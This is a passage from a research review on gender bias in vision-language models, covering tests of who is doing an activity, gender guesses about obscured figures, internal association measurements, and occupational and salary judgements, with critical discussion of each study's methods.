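| NegCLIP | 7 | 9 | 9 | 25 |
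| FLAVA | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |

Men are the expected gender for 19 of the activities and women for 18, so an encoder that always placed "person" closer to "man" would score only 19. The highest scores are convincing because a score of 36 means that the encoder's choice changes with the activity. The lowest scores, 21 and 23 out of 37, are hard to distinguish from chance. The text-encoder explanation is therefore much weaker for some versions of CLIP than for ALIGN or CoCa.

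The choice of activities also biases the test towards the text explanation. Abdollahi and colleagues selected activities that one text model, RoBERTa, strongly associated with one gender, and other text models trained on similar language probably share many of those associations. They report no equivalent test on images alone.

Their other argument, based on the contrast between the two matching tasks, doesn't show whether the bias is in the text encoder or the image encoder. An image encoder might place every repair scene slightly closer to "man", perhaps because most of the repairers in its training pictures were men. That would produce the same pattern as the made-up similarities above, because both pictures show a repair and would shift by the same amount. A biased text encoder and a biased image encoder can therefore give identical results on both tasks. It would help to know whether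 the models with the most biased text encoders also had the largest gaps in caption matching, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

The failure to bind might not come from either encoder alone. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image and text embeddings and found that both record which attribute belongs to which object, such as which of two objects is red. CLIP lost this information when it matched image embeddings against text embeddings, which suggests that the two are poorly aligned. The experiment tested objects and their attributes, so it is only indirect evidence about people and activities.

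On balance, most of these text encoders associate the activities with a gender, and this probably contributes to the 13-point gap. It remains unproven that the encoders are the main source of the gap.

### Recognising the activity in the first place

A model that doesn't recognise a repair has little chance of working out who is doing it. Abdollahi and colleagues tested recognition by asking each encoder to pick the right activity over an average of about 17 others that happen in the same kind of place. Random guessing would be right about 5% or 6% of the time. On the everyday activities, which include baking cake and programming, EVA02 ranked the right one first for 56.4% of pictures with one person and 41.5% of those with two. The figures for CLIP ViT-B-32 were 12.8% and 11.0%. Some of the failure to link an activity to the right person may therefore be a failure to recognise the activity,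 although the alternatives were deliberately similar.

These figures do not separate men from women. The closest evidence on differences between the two comes from a study of object recognition. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023), Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (not the VISOGENDER team) tested whether models recognise objects equally well in pictures of men and of women. They used CLIP and two models that build on it: Detic, which finds objects, and LSeg, which labels each pixel. The test set had 25,215 photographs and 408 kinds of object, each appearing at least 50 times with each gender.

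All three models recognised many objects better in pictures of one gender than the other. For example, they recognised neckties better in pictures of men. Averaging over all the objects hid most of these differences, because some favoured men and others favoured women. The direction was often the same in all three models, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent models would be, since Detic and LSeg both rely on CLIP.

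The differences also tended to match gender associations in word2vec, a word embedding that completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Hall, Gustafson and colleagues take this as a sign that language contributes to the problem. But they also found that the dataset labelled some halter-neck swimsuits as neckties, which made the "neckties" in women's pictures harder to recognise. Hair was probably easier to spot on women because theirs tends to be longer. Men wear most neckties in both news articles and photographs, so a match with word2vec doesn't show that the text caused the error.

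If a model also recognised tools less reliably beside women, it would have less evidence that a woman was the person doing a repair. This would be a third source of error, besides the failure to bind and the preference for the expected gender. The study can't show whether this happens, because each photograph had a label for only one gender and the models had to name objects, not the person using them.

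### Newer models are better at binding, but their gender bias is untested

Generative VLMs can do much better than the encoders in GABInsight. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, made 192 images of two people, one in a red shirt and one in blue, in which one does something to the other, such as pushing, feeding or bandaging. They asked eight openly available models who was doing it. Accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 100%, and many of the errors involved chasing, which is hard to judge from a still picture.

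Some of the same models did badly when asked whether a sentence matched the picture. On Japanese sentences that mentioned the other person first, InternVL3.5-8B was right only 54.5% of the time, although it scored above 99% when asked about the picture or the sentence separately. It answered yes to 90.3% of the false sentences. When Abtahi and Maksud adjusted how readily it answered yes, accuracy rose to 87.8%. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout. A model can therefore identify who is acting and still fail a matching test. GABInsight's results call for caution because matching was its only measure of what the encoders could recognize.

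Matching actions to people is harder in video. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short film clips with coloured boxes around two people, using questions such as "What is the person in the blue box doing?" One of the four options was always what the other person was doing. The best model on the full set of 2,000 questions scored 67.7%. On a smaller set, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 76.0% and humans scored 92.4%. Of 16 models analysed, 13 chose the other person's action more often than if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Fairly recent models thus still have trouble identifying who is doing what in realistic scenes.

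Neither test can detect a gender stereotype, because all the people in ROLECUE look male and ActionLens doesn't compare men with women. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) showed generative VLMs a man and a woman together, and the seven models it checked could tell which was which 99.7% of the time. But the pictures don't contain the answers to its questions, such as which of two latecomers to a board meeting was the secretary. Pronoun tests with two people, such as the one used in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), have correct answers, but their questions are about a person's gender, not who is acting.

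No published test appears to have repeated GABInsight's comparison with generative VLMs, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown. ROLECUE's results suggest a limit on the gap in simple scenes. If a model names the right person in 99% of pictures, with a man acting in half and a woman in the other half, its accuracy for men and its accuracy for women can differ by at most 2 percentage points, because neither can exceed 100%. At 75% overall accuracy, they could differ by as much as 50 points. A stereotype could therefore affect the answer most in crowded or unclear scenes, where models still confuse one person's actions with another's.

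## Guessing a person's gender from the activity

A photograph can clearly show what someone is doing without showing their gender, as when a snowboarder wears a helmet and goggles or a cook stands with their back to the camera. If a model calls such a person "he" or "she", it has to infer the gender from something other than the person, and the activity is an obvious source. Researchers first noticed this in image-captioning models, which often named a gender without being asked.

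### Captions that took the gender from the scene

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, trained an early captioning model called Show and Tell on MS-COCO photographs that showed about three men for every woman. The model then described new photographs from the same collection:

| Word in the caption | Photographs of women | Photographs of men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 46% | 75% |
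| Wrong gender | 34% | 4% |
| Neutral, such as "person" | 20% | 21% |

One test of which part of a picture mattered was to blank out one square at a time and measure how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The most influential square lay on the person in 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen point. In the other 57%, the gender word depended most on something else in the scene. In one photograph, the model called a woman a man, apparently relying most on her laptop.

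Some of the errors followed stereotypes. Among captions about someone with an umbrella, 40% of those written by people mentioned a woman, compared with 64% of the model's. But for kitchen photographs, the model mentioned women less often than people did. Its captions mentioned 59 women for every 100 men, while the human captions mentioned about 95, a high share for this collection. When Burns and colleagues masked out the people entirely, the ordinary versions of the model still mentioned men more than three times as often as women, close to the proportion in the training photographs.

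Training on equal numbers of men and women hardly helped: the model still gave the wrong gender for 33.8% of the women. Burns and colleagues had more success with Equalizer, a version with two extra penalties during training. When the person is masked, the penalty is the difference between the probabilities of the two words:

|P(woman) − P(man)|

When the person is visible, the penalty compares the wrong word with the right one. For a picture of a woman it is approximately

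P(man) / P(woman)

If the model gives "man" a probability of 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3, this second penalty is 0.4. The penalty depends only on the ratio of "man" to "woman", so the model can still write "person". Equalizer gave the wrong gender for 13% of women, down from 34%, while the figure for men stayed below 5%. It also used neutral words more often, for 30% of women and 36% of men, and the share of men it correctly called men fell from 75% to 59%.

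### The annotators guessed as well

Burns and colleagues noticed that the people who wrote the MS-COCO captions also named a gender when the picture did not show one. In *Fairness in AI Systems*, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2018) collected several such pictures for which every annotator had written "man", including one of a distant surfer.

*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) gives examples of annotators guessing a person's gender from unclear photographs. Each photograph usually has five captions by different people. For a blurry picture of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For someone asleep under a blanket, three wrote "woman" or "girl" and two wrote "child". For a snowboarder too small and wrapped up to identify, two captions described a woman, two described a man and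 the fifth used "snowboarder". Bhargava judged that guesses of "male" were much more common overall, but did not count them, because separating guesses from correct readings would mean deciding how clearly each picture shows the person's gender.

In 77 training pictures, four annotators described a woman and one described a man. The reverse happened in only 47, even though the collection has many more pictures of men. If the majority was right each time, annotators were almost three times as likely to mistake a woman for a man as the reverse, relative to the number of pictures on which all five agreed. They also used neutral words more often for men. Among the pictures with four or five captions naming the same gender and none naming the other, one annotator wrote something like "person" for 39% of the men and 31% of the women.

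A model trained on these captions learns to guess, and a test that relies on them can count its guesses as correct. Burns and colleagues counted a photograph as showing a man if at least one caption contained "man" and none contained "woman", so if the annotators had guessed from the motorcycle, a model that did the same was marked correct. The 34% and 4% above therefore probably understate how often the model relied on the scene.

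### VISOGENDER's tests of pronouns and image search

VISOGENDER avoids this problem by using photographs in which the person's gender presentation is visible. Hall and colleagues chose 23 occupations and balanced the number of men and women in each. Every occupation has 10 pictures of one person and 20 of a professional with someone else, such as a doctor with a patient. The model chooses between "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". The table shows accuracy for two contrastive encoders, CLIP and SLIP, and two captioning models, BLIP-2 and GIT. The accuracy gap is in brackets and is positive when the model does better on pictures where the professional is a man.

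| Model | One person | Two people of the same gender | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% (−14 points) | 79% (−18) | 36% (−35) |
| SLIP | 77% (+14) | 51% (+12) | 34% (+17) |
| BLIP-2 | 92% (−9) | 93% (+6) | 60% (+9) |
| GIT | 96% (−7) | 97% (−7) | 48% (−47) |

When the picture shows a man and a woman, CLIP is right 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. It is right about 18% of the time when the professional is a man and 54% when the professional is a woman, so it chose "her" for roughly two-thirds of these pictures. This resembles the failure in GABInsight to connect an activity with the right person, but here CLIP also favors "her".

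That preference doesn't have to come from the job. Hall and colleagues compared each occupation's accuracy gap with the share of its US workers who are women. BLIP-2 was relatively better at men's pronouns in jobs with few women, such as engineer, which fits the stereotype. CLIP showed no such pattern, so it seems to lean towards "her" regardless of the job.

In searches with a neutral caption, CLIP leaned towards men instead. Hall and colleagues' Bias@10 score is zero when the first ten results are evenly split and positive when men are over-represented. CLIP averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across occupations, so some occupations leaned towards women. SLIP averaged 0.00. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Wolfe and Caliskan found CLIP applies the plain label "person" more readily to white and male faces and marks gender explicitly for others. This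 could explain both of CLIP's results, since a neutral caption would match men better and a caption with "her" would match women especially well.

Newer generative VLMs vary widely on the same pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that in pictures with two people, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 45 percentage points higher for women than for men. Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 36 points higher for men, and Qwen3-VL-8B's differed by less than 4 points. Example images in the prompt can shift these figures a lot. When captioning MS-COCO photographs, all six models tested had gaps under 2 points, compared with 30 points for the model from 2018.

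Some of that improvement may come from models mentioning gender less often, since a gender-neutral caption counts as correct in both tests. On another set of photographs, Phi-3.5-vision and InternVL3.5 mentioned a gender in fewer than one in five captions.

### What models answer when the picture hides the person's gender

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used 15 occupations, including chefs, to study what a model does when it can only guess a person's gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work for each occupation, and a human annotator removed any picture with visible gender markers. The four models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

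When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually calling the person male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male. The forced-choice question was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows the share of pictures for which each model answered "male".

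| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
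| Florist | 66.0% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Waiter | 69.8% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

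Makeup artist is the only occupation that all four models mostly called female. The models answered "male" for between 76% and 88% of the pictures. A model that always named the more common gender in each job would answer "male" for six of the 15 occupations, or 40% of the pictures. That strategy would explain the answers for chefs, but not the rest of the table.

The occupation still made a large difference to the answers, but they didn't closely match the share of men and women in each job. Nurses and hairdressers are both about 90% women, but Qwen2-VL labeled 33% of the nurses and 88% of the hairdressers as male. Pilots got more "female" answers than waiters. Differences between the sets of pictures, such as the clothes, may explain some of this.

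Marin-Llobet and colleagues also prompted Qwen2-VL to list the visible details before guessing the person's gender. For a construction worker, it cited the high-visibility jacket and the drill. For a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male". This shows that the model can write out a stereotype and still answer against it. It is weaker evidence of why the model gave that answer, because a model's written explanation may not match the computation behind its answer.

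The forced choice encourages the model to guess, so its answers can differ from its own descriptions. LLaVA spontaneously described 27% of the hairdressers as female and 8% as male, but answered "male" for 97% of them when it had to choose.

The generated pictures may also be biased toward men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators drew men 68.3% of the time for professions without a strong stereotype. A faceless figure could therefore have a slightly masculine build that one annotator missed, and the vision-language models would then be reading the picture correctly. In a check with real photographs, the forced-choice answers closely matched those for the generated pictures, but the check covered only construction workers and nurses, with 10 images per condition, and the nurse set included doctors. The vision-language models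 are also small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the large models that most people use now.

### Measuring the association inside the model

A neutral description could come from a model with no association or from one that has an association that doesn't appear in its text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore measured associations inside the models, as the picture's visual tokens pass through the language model's layers (its successive processing steps). They call their measure the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS).

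1. Take 21 words associated with women and 21 associated with men. Embed each word with the model's own text encoder and give it a value g of +1 for women or −1 for men.
2. Take the vector of one visual token t at one layer ℓ and project it into the same space as the words, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the k words with the highest cosine similarity to the token, where k is normally 20, and average their values:

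   LALS(t, ℓ) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

4. Pick the 5% of tokens with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and average them to get the picture's score at that layer.

If 14 of a token's 20 nearest words are associated with women and 6 with men, its score is (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. A negative score means that more of the words are associated with men. Because of step 4, a small part of the picture can determine the whole score.

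The measure passed several checks. In a kitchen scene, scores leaned male where a man was added and female where a woman was added. Ten pictures without people averaged +0.001, so an empty kitchen did not lean towards women. Randomly reassigning the words' values removed 98% of the signal. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on pictures with visible gender and applied it to the obscured figures. Its results correlated with LALS at 0.52, which suggests that the two overlap but do not measure quite the same thing.

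Across the layers, the occupations followed three patterns. For firefighters and construction workers, the scores leaned male from the start and mostly moved further that way. For nurses and makeup artists, the scores leaned female, peaked about 70% to 80% of the way through the network, and then partly declined. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores also leaned female in the middle layers, but they dropped sharply near the end, sometimes becoming male, and the models mostly answered "male". No occupation leaned male in the middle layers and then got mostly "female" answers.

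Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. The pattern appeared in all four models, though in LLaVA the female scores shrank towards zero without turning male. The grouping is not clear-cut, because it depends partly on the answers. Preschool teachers got 53% "male" answers on average across the four models, so a few different answers would have put them in the same group as nurses.

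Clothing colour changed the scores considerably. In otherwise identical pictures, a pink hat cut a construction worker's male-leaning score by about half, and a nurse's female-leaning score was more than twice as high in pink scrubs as in blue ones. An occupation's score therefore reflects the person's clothing as well as the model's association between the activity and gender. The test covered only Qwen2-VL and measured its internal scores, not its answers.

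Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and avoid offensive output, seems to strengthen the suppression without creating it, at least in Qwen2-VL. The base version of that model, which has not had this training, showed the same profiles with a milder late decline. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave the model only the names of occupations, without a picture, the female association of words like "nurse" grew towards the final layers. They conclude that the collapse is specific to images and that the associations originate in the vision encoder. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a word naming a job and a patch of a picture differ in many ways besides where they come from.

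### Changing the association to see whether the answer changes

A score that goes along with an answer may have no part in producing it. To test this, Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered Qwen2-VL's visual tokens while the model was running. They subtracted the average embedding of the men's words from that of the women's words and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a gender direction **d**. At layer 16, near the female peak, they then removed the part of each visual token's vector **h** that lay along it:

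**h** ← **h** − (**h** · **d**) **d**

With 20 pictures per occupation, the share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. It stayed at 0% for firefighters. The drop for nurses is substantial, at seven pictures, but the drop for librarians is only two.

The share of "male" answers for nurses rose from 35% to 70%, whereas a model with no preference should move towards an even split when it has no gender signal.

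In the reverse experiment, adding a female direction to the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, averaged over three occupations for which its answer had mostly been "male". In LLaVA, the share reached about 97%. Adding a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. The two experiments are good evidence that the middle-layer association affects the answer, but they don't identify which components suppress it later.

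Systems that reuse the embeddings may inherit the association without the suppression. In a small pilot, Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for the clearly gendered pictures most similar to each obscured figure. For florists and preschool teachers, about 70% to 80% of these pictures showed women, although the answer for the same kinds of figures was mostly "male". But the women in the comparison pictures were indoors and the men outdoors, so the embeddings may have matched the setting.

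### A default to "male" and a stereotype about the activity

A model guessing the gender of a hidden person can show two different biases. It may follow a stereotype, calling a firefighter male because firefighting is seen as "men's work", or it may default to male whatever the activity, calling even a babysitter male. Both lead to "male" for firefighters, so a test made up of male-typed jobs cannot tell them apart. On female-typed work, the stereotype makes a model mistake men for women, while the default makes it mistake women for men.

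A simple equation shows how a model can have both:

log [P(male) / P(female)] = b + s

Here b is the default, the same for every activity, and s is the effect of the activity itself, which is negative for female-typed work. With b = 2 and s = −1, the probability of "male" is 73%. With a much stronger stereotype, s = −4, it is 12%. These probabilities are close to Qwen2-VL's figures for babysitters and makeup artists. Without the default, the babysitter's 73% would fall to 27%. A model can therefore answer "male" for most babysitters and still have the stereotype, and correcting only the default would make the stereotype visible in its answers.

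People show the same combination. In *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015) showed 228 students line drawings of adults with short hair, loose clothes and no explicit gender cues. The students could answer "male", "female" or "I don't know". They mostly answered "male" and chose "I don't know" only 6% to 8% of the time, so the default did not depend on a forced choice. The lead of "male" over "female" shrank by 32 percentage points when the same adult appeared with a child, and by 39 when the adult was helping the child, but "male" stayed ahead in every condition.

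The source of the models' default is still unclear. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that it simply reflects a surplus of men in the training data, because the default also appears for occupations whose pictures are not mostly of men. Their objection doesn't rule this out, because a model that cannot see the person might fall back on the overall share of men in its data, whatever the occupation. The captioning model from 2018 did roughly that when the people were masked out. The annotators' habit of writing "man" for figures they could not identify would add to this effect.

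The results so far only partly answer the question for cooking, because the default and the workforce both favour "male" for chefs. A figure seen from behind at a home stove would be a better test, because the stereotype there favours "female" while the default is still "male".

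## Judging who suits a job or a task

Even when a picture clearly shows a man or a woman, the person's gender can affect what else a model concludes about them. Researchers have asked VLMs what job someone has, whether the person would be good at a job, and what salary the person should get. Most nurses are women, so gender is some help in guessing whether a stranger in a hospital is a nurse, but it is almost no help in judging whether that stranger would make a good engineer.

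### Doctor or nurse

A fair test needs pictures of men and women that match in everything else. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) introduced PAIRS, an early set of matched images for testing generative VLMs. They used the image generator Midjourney to create 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. In 20 of the scenes, the person could plausibly have either of two jobs, one done mostly by men in the United States and the other mostly by women. For example, someone in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and someone wearing a headset could be a system administrator or a receptionist.

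Fraser and Kiritchenko asked four models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP, questions such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse? Choose only one." They asked about each picture three times and scored each answer +1 if it named the male-dominated job, −1 if it named the female-dominated job, and 0 if it was a refusal or anything else. Each model gave 120 answers about men and 120 about women. If a model chose the male-dominated job in 80 of its answers about men and the female-dominated job in the other 40, its average score for men would be (80 − 40) / 120 = 0.33.

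An unbiased model can have a nonzero score, as long as its scores for men and women are equal. For example, it might call all four people in scrubs doctors because of something else in the scene. All four models scored significantly higher for men. They tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses, and to call a man standing in a restaurant the manager and a woman a server. These examples are less certain than the averages because each model gave only six answers per gender for each scene. The models could have answered that the picture didn't contain enough information, but none did so in more than 14% of cases.

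Accurate statistics alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a hospital has three nurses for every doctor, half the doctors are women, and 87% of the nurses are women, as in the US workforce. A man working there has a 56% chance of being a doctor, and a woman has a 16% chance. A model that used these figures and always gave the likelier answer would call every man a doctor and every woman a nurse. It would be right about most people but wrong about every female doctor. The models fail the standard of equal rates on PAIRS, but this result doesn't show that they rate women as less suited to medicine.

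### Choosing between similar jobs

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test, with 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations. Each picture has an intended answer. An image generator drew a person in a particular job, and an editing model then changed the person's gender while leaving much of the rest of the picture unchanged. Automatic filters kept only images with exactly one person of the intended gender, but didn't check whether the job was recognisable. The VLM had to choose between the intended job and a similar one dominated by the other gender, such as chief executive and executive secretary.

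The measure is how much a change of gender shifts the probability of the intended job. Take pilots and flight attendants, with made-up numbers:

| Picture | Probability of the correct job if a man | If a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Flight attendant | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The bias for the pair is half of 0.20 − (−0.10), or 0.15. A positive value means the model links the male-dominated job with men more than it links the female-dominated job with men.

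Across 15 open models and 486 pairs of occupations, the average effect of gender, ignoring its direction, was only about 3 percentage points. In the most affected models, however, it reached 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist, 34 for chief executive and executive secretary, and 25 for pilot and flight attendant. The average can therefore be small even when gender strongly affects particular choices.

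Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. Their results for the main version of the test do show this, but they also suggest a less worrying explanation for part of it:

| Model | Accuracy | Change in accuracy when the two options swap places | Average gender effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 96 points | 1.9 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59% | 81 points | 2.9 points |
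| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 68% | 60 points | 3.3 points |
| InstructBLIP | 78% | 14 points | 4.1 points |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 78% | 9 points | 6.5 points |

LLaVA-1.5-7B almost always chose the option in the same position, whatever the picture showed. A model that doesn't use the picture can hardly show a gender bias, so LLaVA's low bias score isn't a sign of fairness. Some of the increase in bias among better models comes from their ability to do the task, but their bias is still real.

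In the main version, the question also stated the gender, as in "What is the male's occupation in this image?" To separate the effect of the picture from that of the word, Xiao and colleagues tested two other versions. In one, the question said "person" and only the picture changed. In the other, they greyed out the person and changed only the word. The picture and the word had similar effects. Occupations that leaned towards men in one version mostly did so in the other, with an average correlation of 0.77 across models.

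Across occupations, a model's bias also correlated with the share of men or women in the job, at 0.68 on average. This is good evidence that the models' associations resemble real imbalances, but the test's design inflates the figure. Every question compares a job held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, so a model that only distinguished between these two groups of jobs would already produce a substantial correlation. Financial managers were an exception. Most are women in the statistics the test uses, but InstructBLIP associated the job more with men in eight of its ten comparisons.

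Xiao and colleagues also gave ten of the most biased pairs to two commercial models. GPT-4o showed notably low bias, and Gemini-Pro showed nearly three times as much. In the journal version of *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 19 open models and again found widespread gender bias.

### Would this person be a good developer?

Neither test has models judge whether someone would be good at a job. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* comes closer, with questions about personality, skills and suitability that a photograph cannot answer. It tested 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters on 5,000 real photographs, balanced by gender. The researchers first used another VLM to remove photographs in which it could recognise a particular job. They then asked the 22 models about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills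 and 40 occupations, for example "Can this person work independently?" and "Would developer be a better fit for this person?" The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers varied both the wording and the order of the options.

The bias measure is the yes-rate gap, the difference between the average probability of "yes" for men and for women:

yes-rate gap = mean P(yes) for men − mean P(yes) for women

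Suppose a model answering the question about a developer gives "yes" probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 for two men, and 0.62 and 0.52 for two women. The averages are 0.65 and 0.57, so the yes-rate gap is +0.08. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will still say yes to all four people. The yes-rate gap, a form of selection gap, can therefore reveal a preference even when it changes no answer. A user would notice this preference only when a decision was close, or if a program ranked people by their probabilities.

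In the study, a model counted as biased on an item if the difference between men and women was significant at p < 0.001. That threshold makes false positives less likely, but a small gap can still meet it. With 500 photographs of each gender, and probabilities that typically vary by 0.2 from one photograph to the next, a gap of about 4 percentage points would be enough.

The models credited women more often than men with five of the 21 skills: communicating effectively, maintaining consistency, multitasking, planning effectively and following protocols. They clearly favoured men only for leading and working under pressure. This only partly matches the stereotypes that psychologists describe, in which people see men as more assertive and independent and women as more caring. For example, the models didn't credit men more often with working independently. They mostly associated positive traits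 such as "friendly" and "creative" with women and negative ones such as "arrogant" and "moody" with men, although they also associated "wise" and "humble" more with men.

Occupations followed a different pattern, much closer to real-world imbalances. The five that leaned most towards men were construction worker, labourer, carpenter, mechanic and chief. The five that leaned most towards women were hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary and receptionist. A model can therefore rate women higher on skills and still rate them lower on suitability for jobs that men usually do. This makes a single score for "bias against women" hard to interpret.

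The jobs closest to cooking, programming and housework gave these results:

| Occupation | Direction in the models | US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Men | Mostly men |
| Cook | Women | Slightly more men |
| Cleaner | Men | 88% women |
| Housekeeper | Not consistent | Counted together with cleaners |

The result for cooks doesn't match the paid workforce, though it does match unpaid cooking, which women do more of. The result for cleaners is harder to explain. The comparison may be part of the problem, since the 88% is for "Maids and housekeeping cleaners", while a model might take "cleaner" to mean someone who cleans offices or streets. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues also found that four VLMs answered "male" for almost all faceless maids and cleaners, so the lean towards men appears in two quite different tests.

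As in GenderBias-VL, some of the most capable models had the strongest occupational bias. Three of the InternVL2 models showed a significant gap for more than 80% of the occupations, compared with less than 40% for most models in the older LLaVA-1.5 series. Bias also seemed to depend on the language model inside the VLM. Two LLaVA-1.6 models built on Vicuna were among the less biased, while two built on other language models were among the most biased.

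Larger models also more often answered "unsure", which is the right answer to all these questions. InternVL2-26B did so 57% of the time, but 12 of the 22 models did so less than 15% of the time. Despite answering "unsure" so often, InternVL2-26B was still among the models with significant gaps in the probability of "yes" for most occupations. The study also tested ways to reduce the bias, and further training worked best overall.

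### Changing only the face

Because the study used ordinary photographs, the men and women in them could differ in clothing, expression or surroundings. A model that favours people in suits for management jobs would seem to favour men if more of the men wore suits. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by editing only the face in real photographs. Its image collection, FOCUS, starts from eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. An image-editing model made ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of two genders and five racial groups, for a total of 480 images.

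The clothes, pose and background were supposed to stay the same, and they mostly did. The average difference between versions was more than six times as large inside the face as outside it, although hair could change where necessary to make the new face look natural. Putting a woman's face on a man's body might create a mismatch that affects the answers. But when Chen and colleagues kept only the images in which the edited gender matched the original person's, the gender differences persisted and were only slightly smaller.

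REFLECT, the set of tests that goes with FOCUS, has three tasks. In the two-way choice, a model is given two versions of the same photograph and picks the person who seems to earn more, be better educated, or be more comfortable to approach for directions. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and kept the result only if the model chose the same person both times. In the multiple-choice task, the model selects a salary bracket or an education level for the person in a single picture. In the salary task, it is told to act as a hiring manager and recommend an annual salary based on a portrait, a job title and a short biography.

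The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek-VL2 mostly chose the same option in the multiple-choice task, so its average gaps on that task were uninformative. The detailed results for the other tasks cover only three or four models.

| Question | Gender result | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Which person earns more? | Men favoured | GPT-5, Gemini, Llama, Qwen |
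| Which person is better educated? | Men favoured by GPT-5 and Gemini; weaker and mixed in the others | GPT-5, Gemini, Llama, Qwen |
| Which person would you rather approach? | Women favoured | GPT-5, Gemini, Llama, Qwen |
| What is this person's salary bracket? | Higher for men | GPT-5, Gemini, Llama, Qwen |
| What is this person's education level? | Higher for women in GPT-5 and Llama, for men in Qwen | GPT-5, Gemini, Llama, Qwen |
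| What salary should this candidate get? | Depended on the model and job | GPT-5, Gemini, Llama |

The models were very consistent in choosing men as the higher earners. When Chen and colleagues repeated that comparison with some randomness in the models' answers, the win rate for gender was 98.6%, where 50% would mean no preference. Race also mattered, as the models often chose white men as the higher earners and seldom chose Black women, whoever the other person was.

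However, the prompt for the two-way choice presented the task as part of a study of stereotypes. It instructed the models to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements were socially undesirable. A model that has learned the stereotype and follows the instruction should answer "the man". The result is good evidence that the models have learned the stereotype and can apply it to faces, but much weaker evidence that they would use it in a hiring decision.

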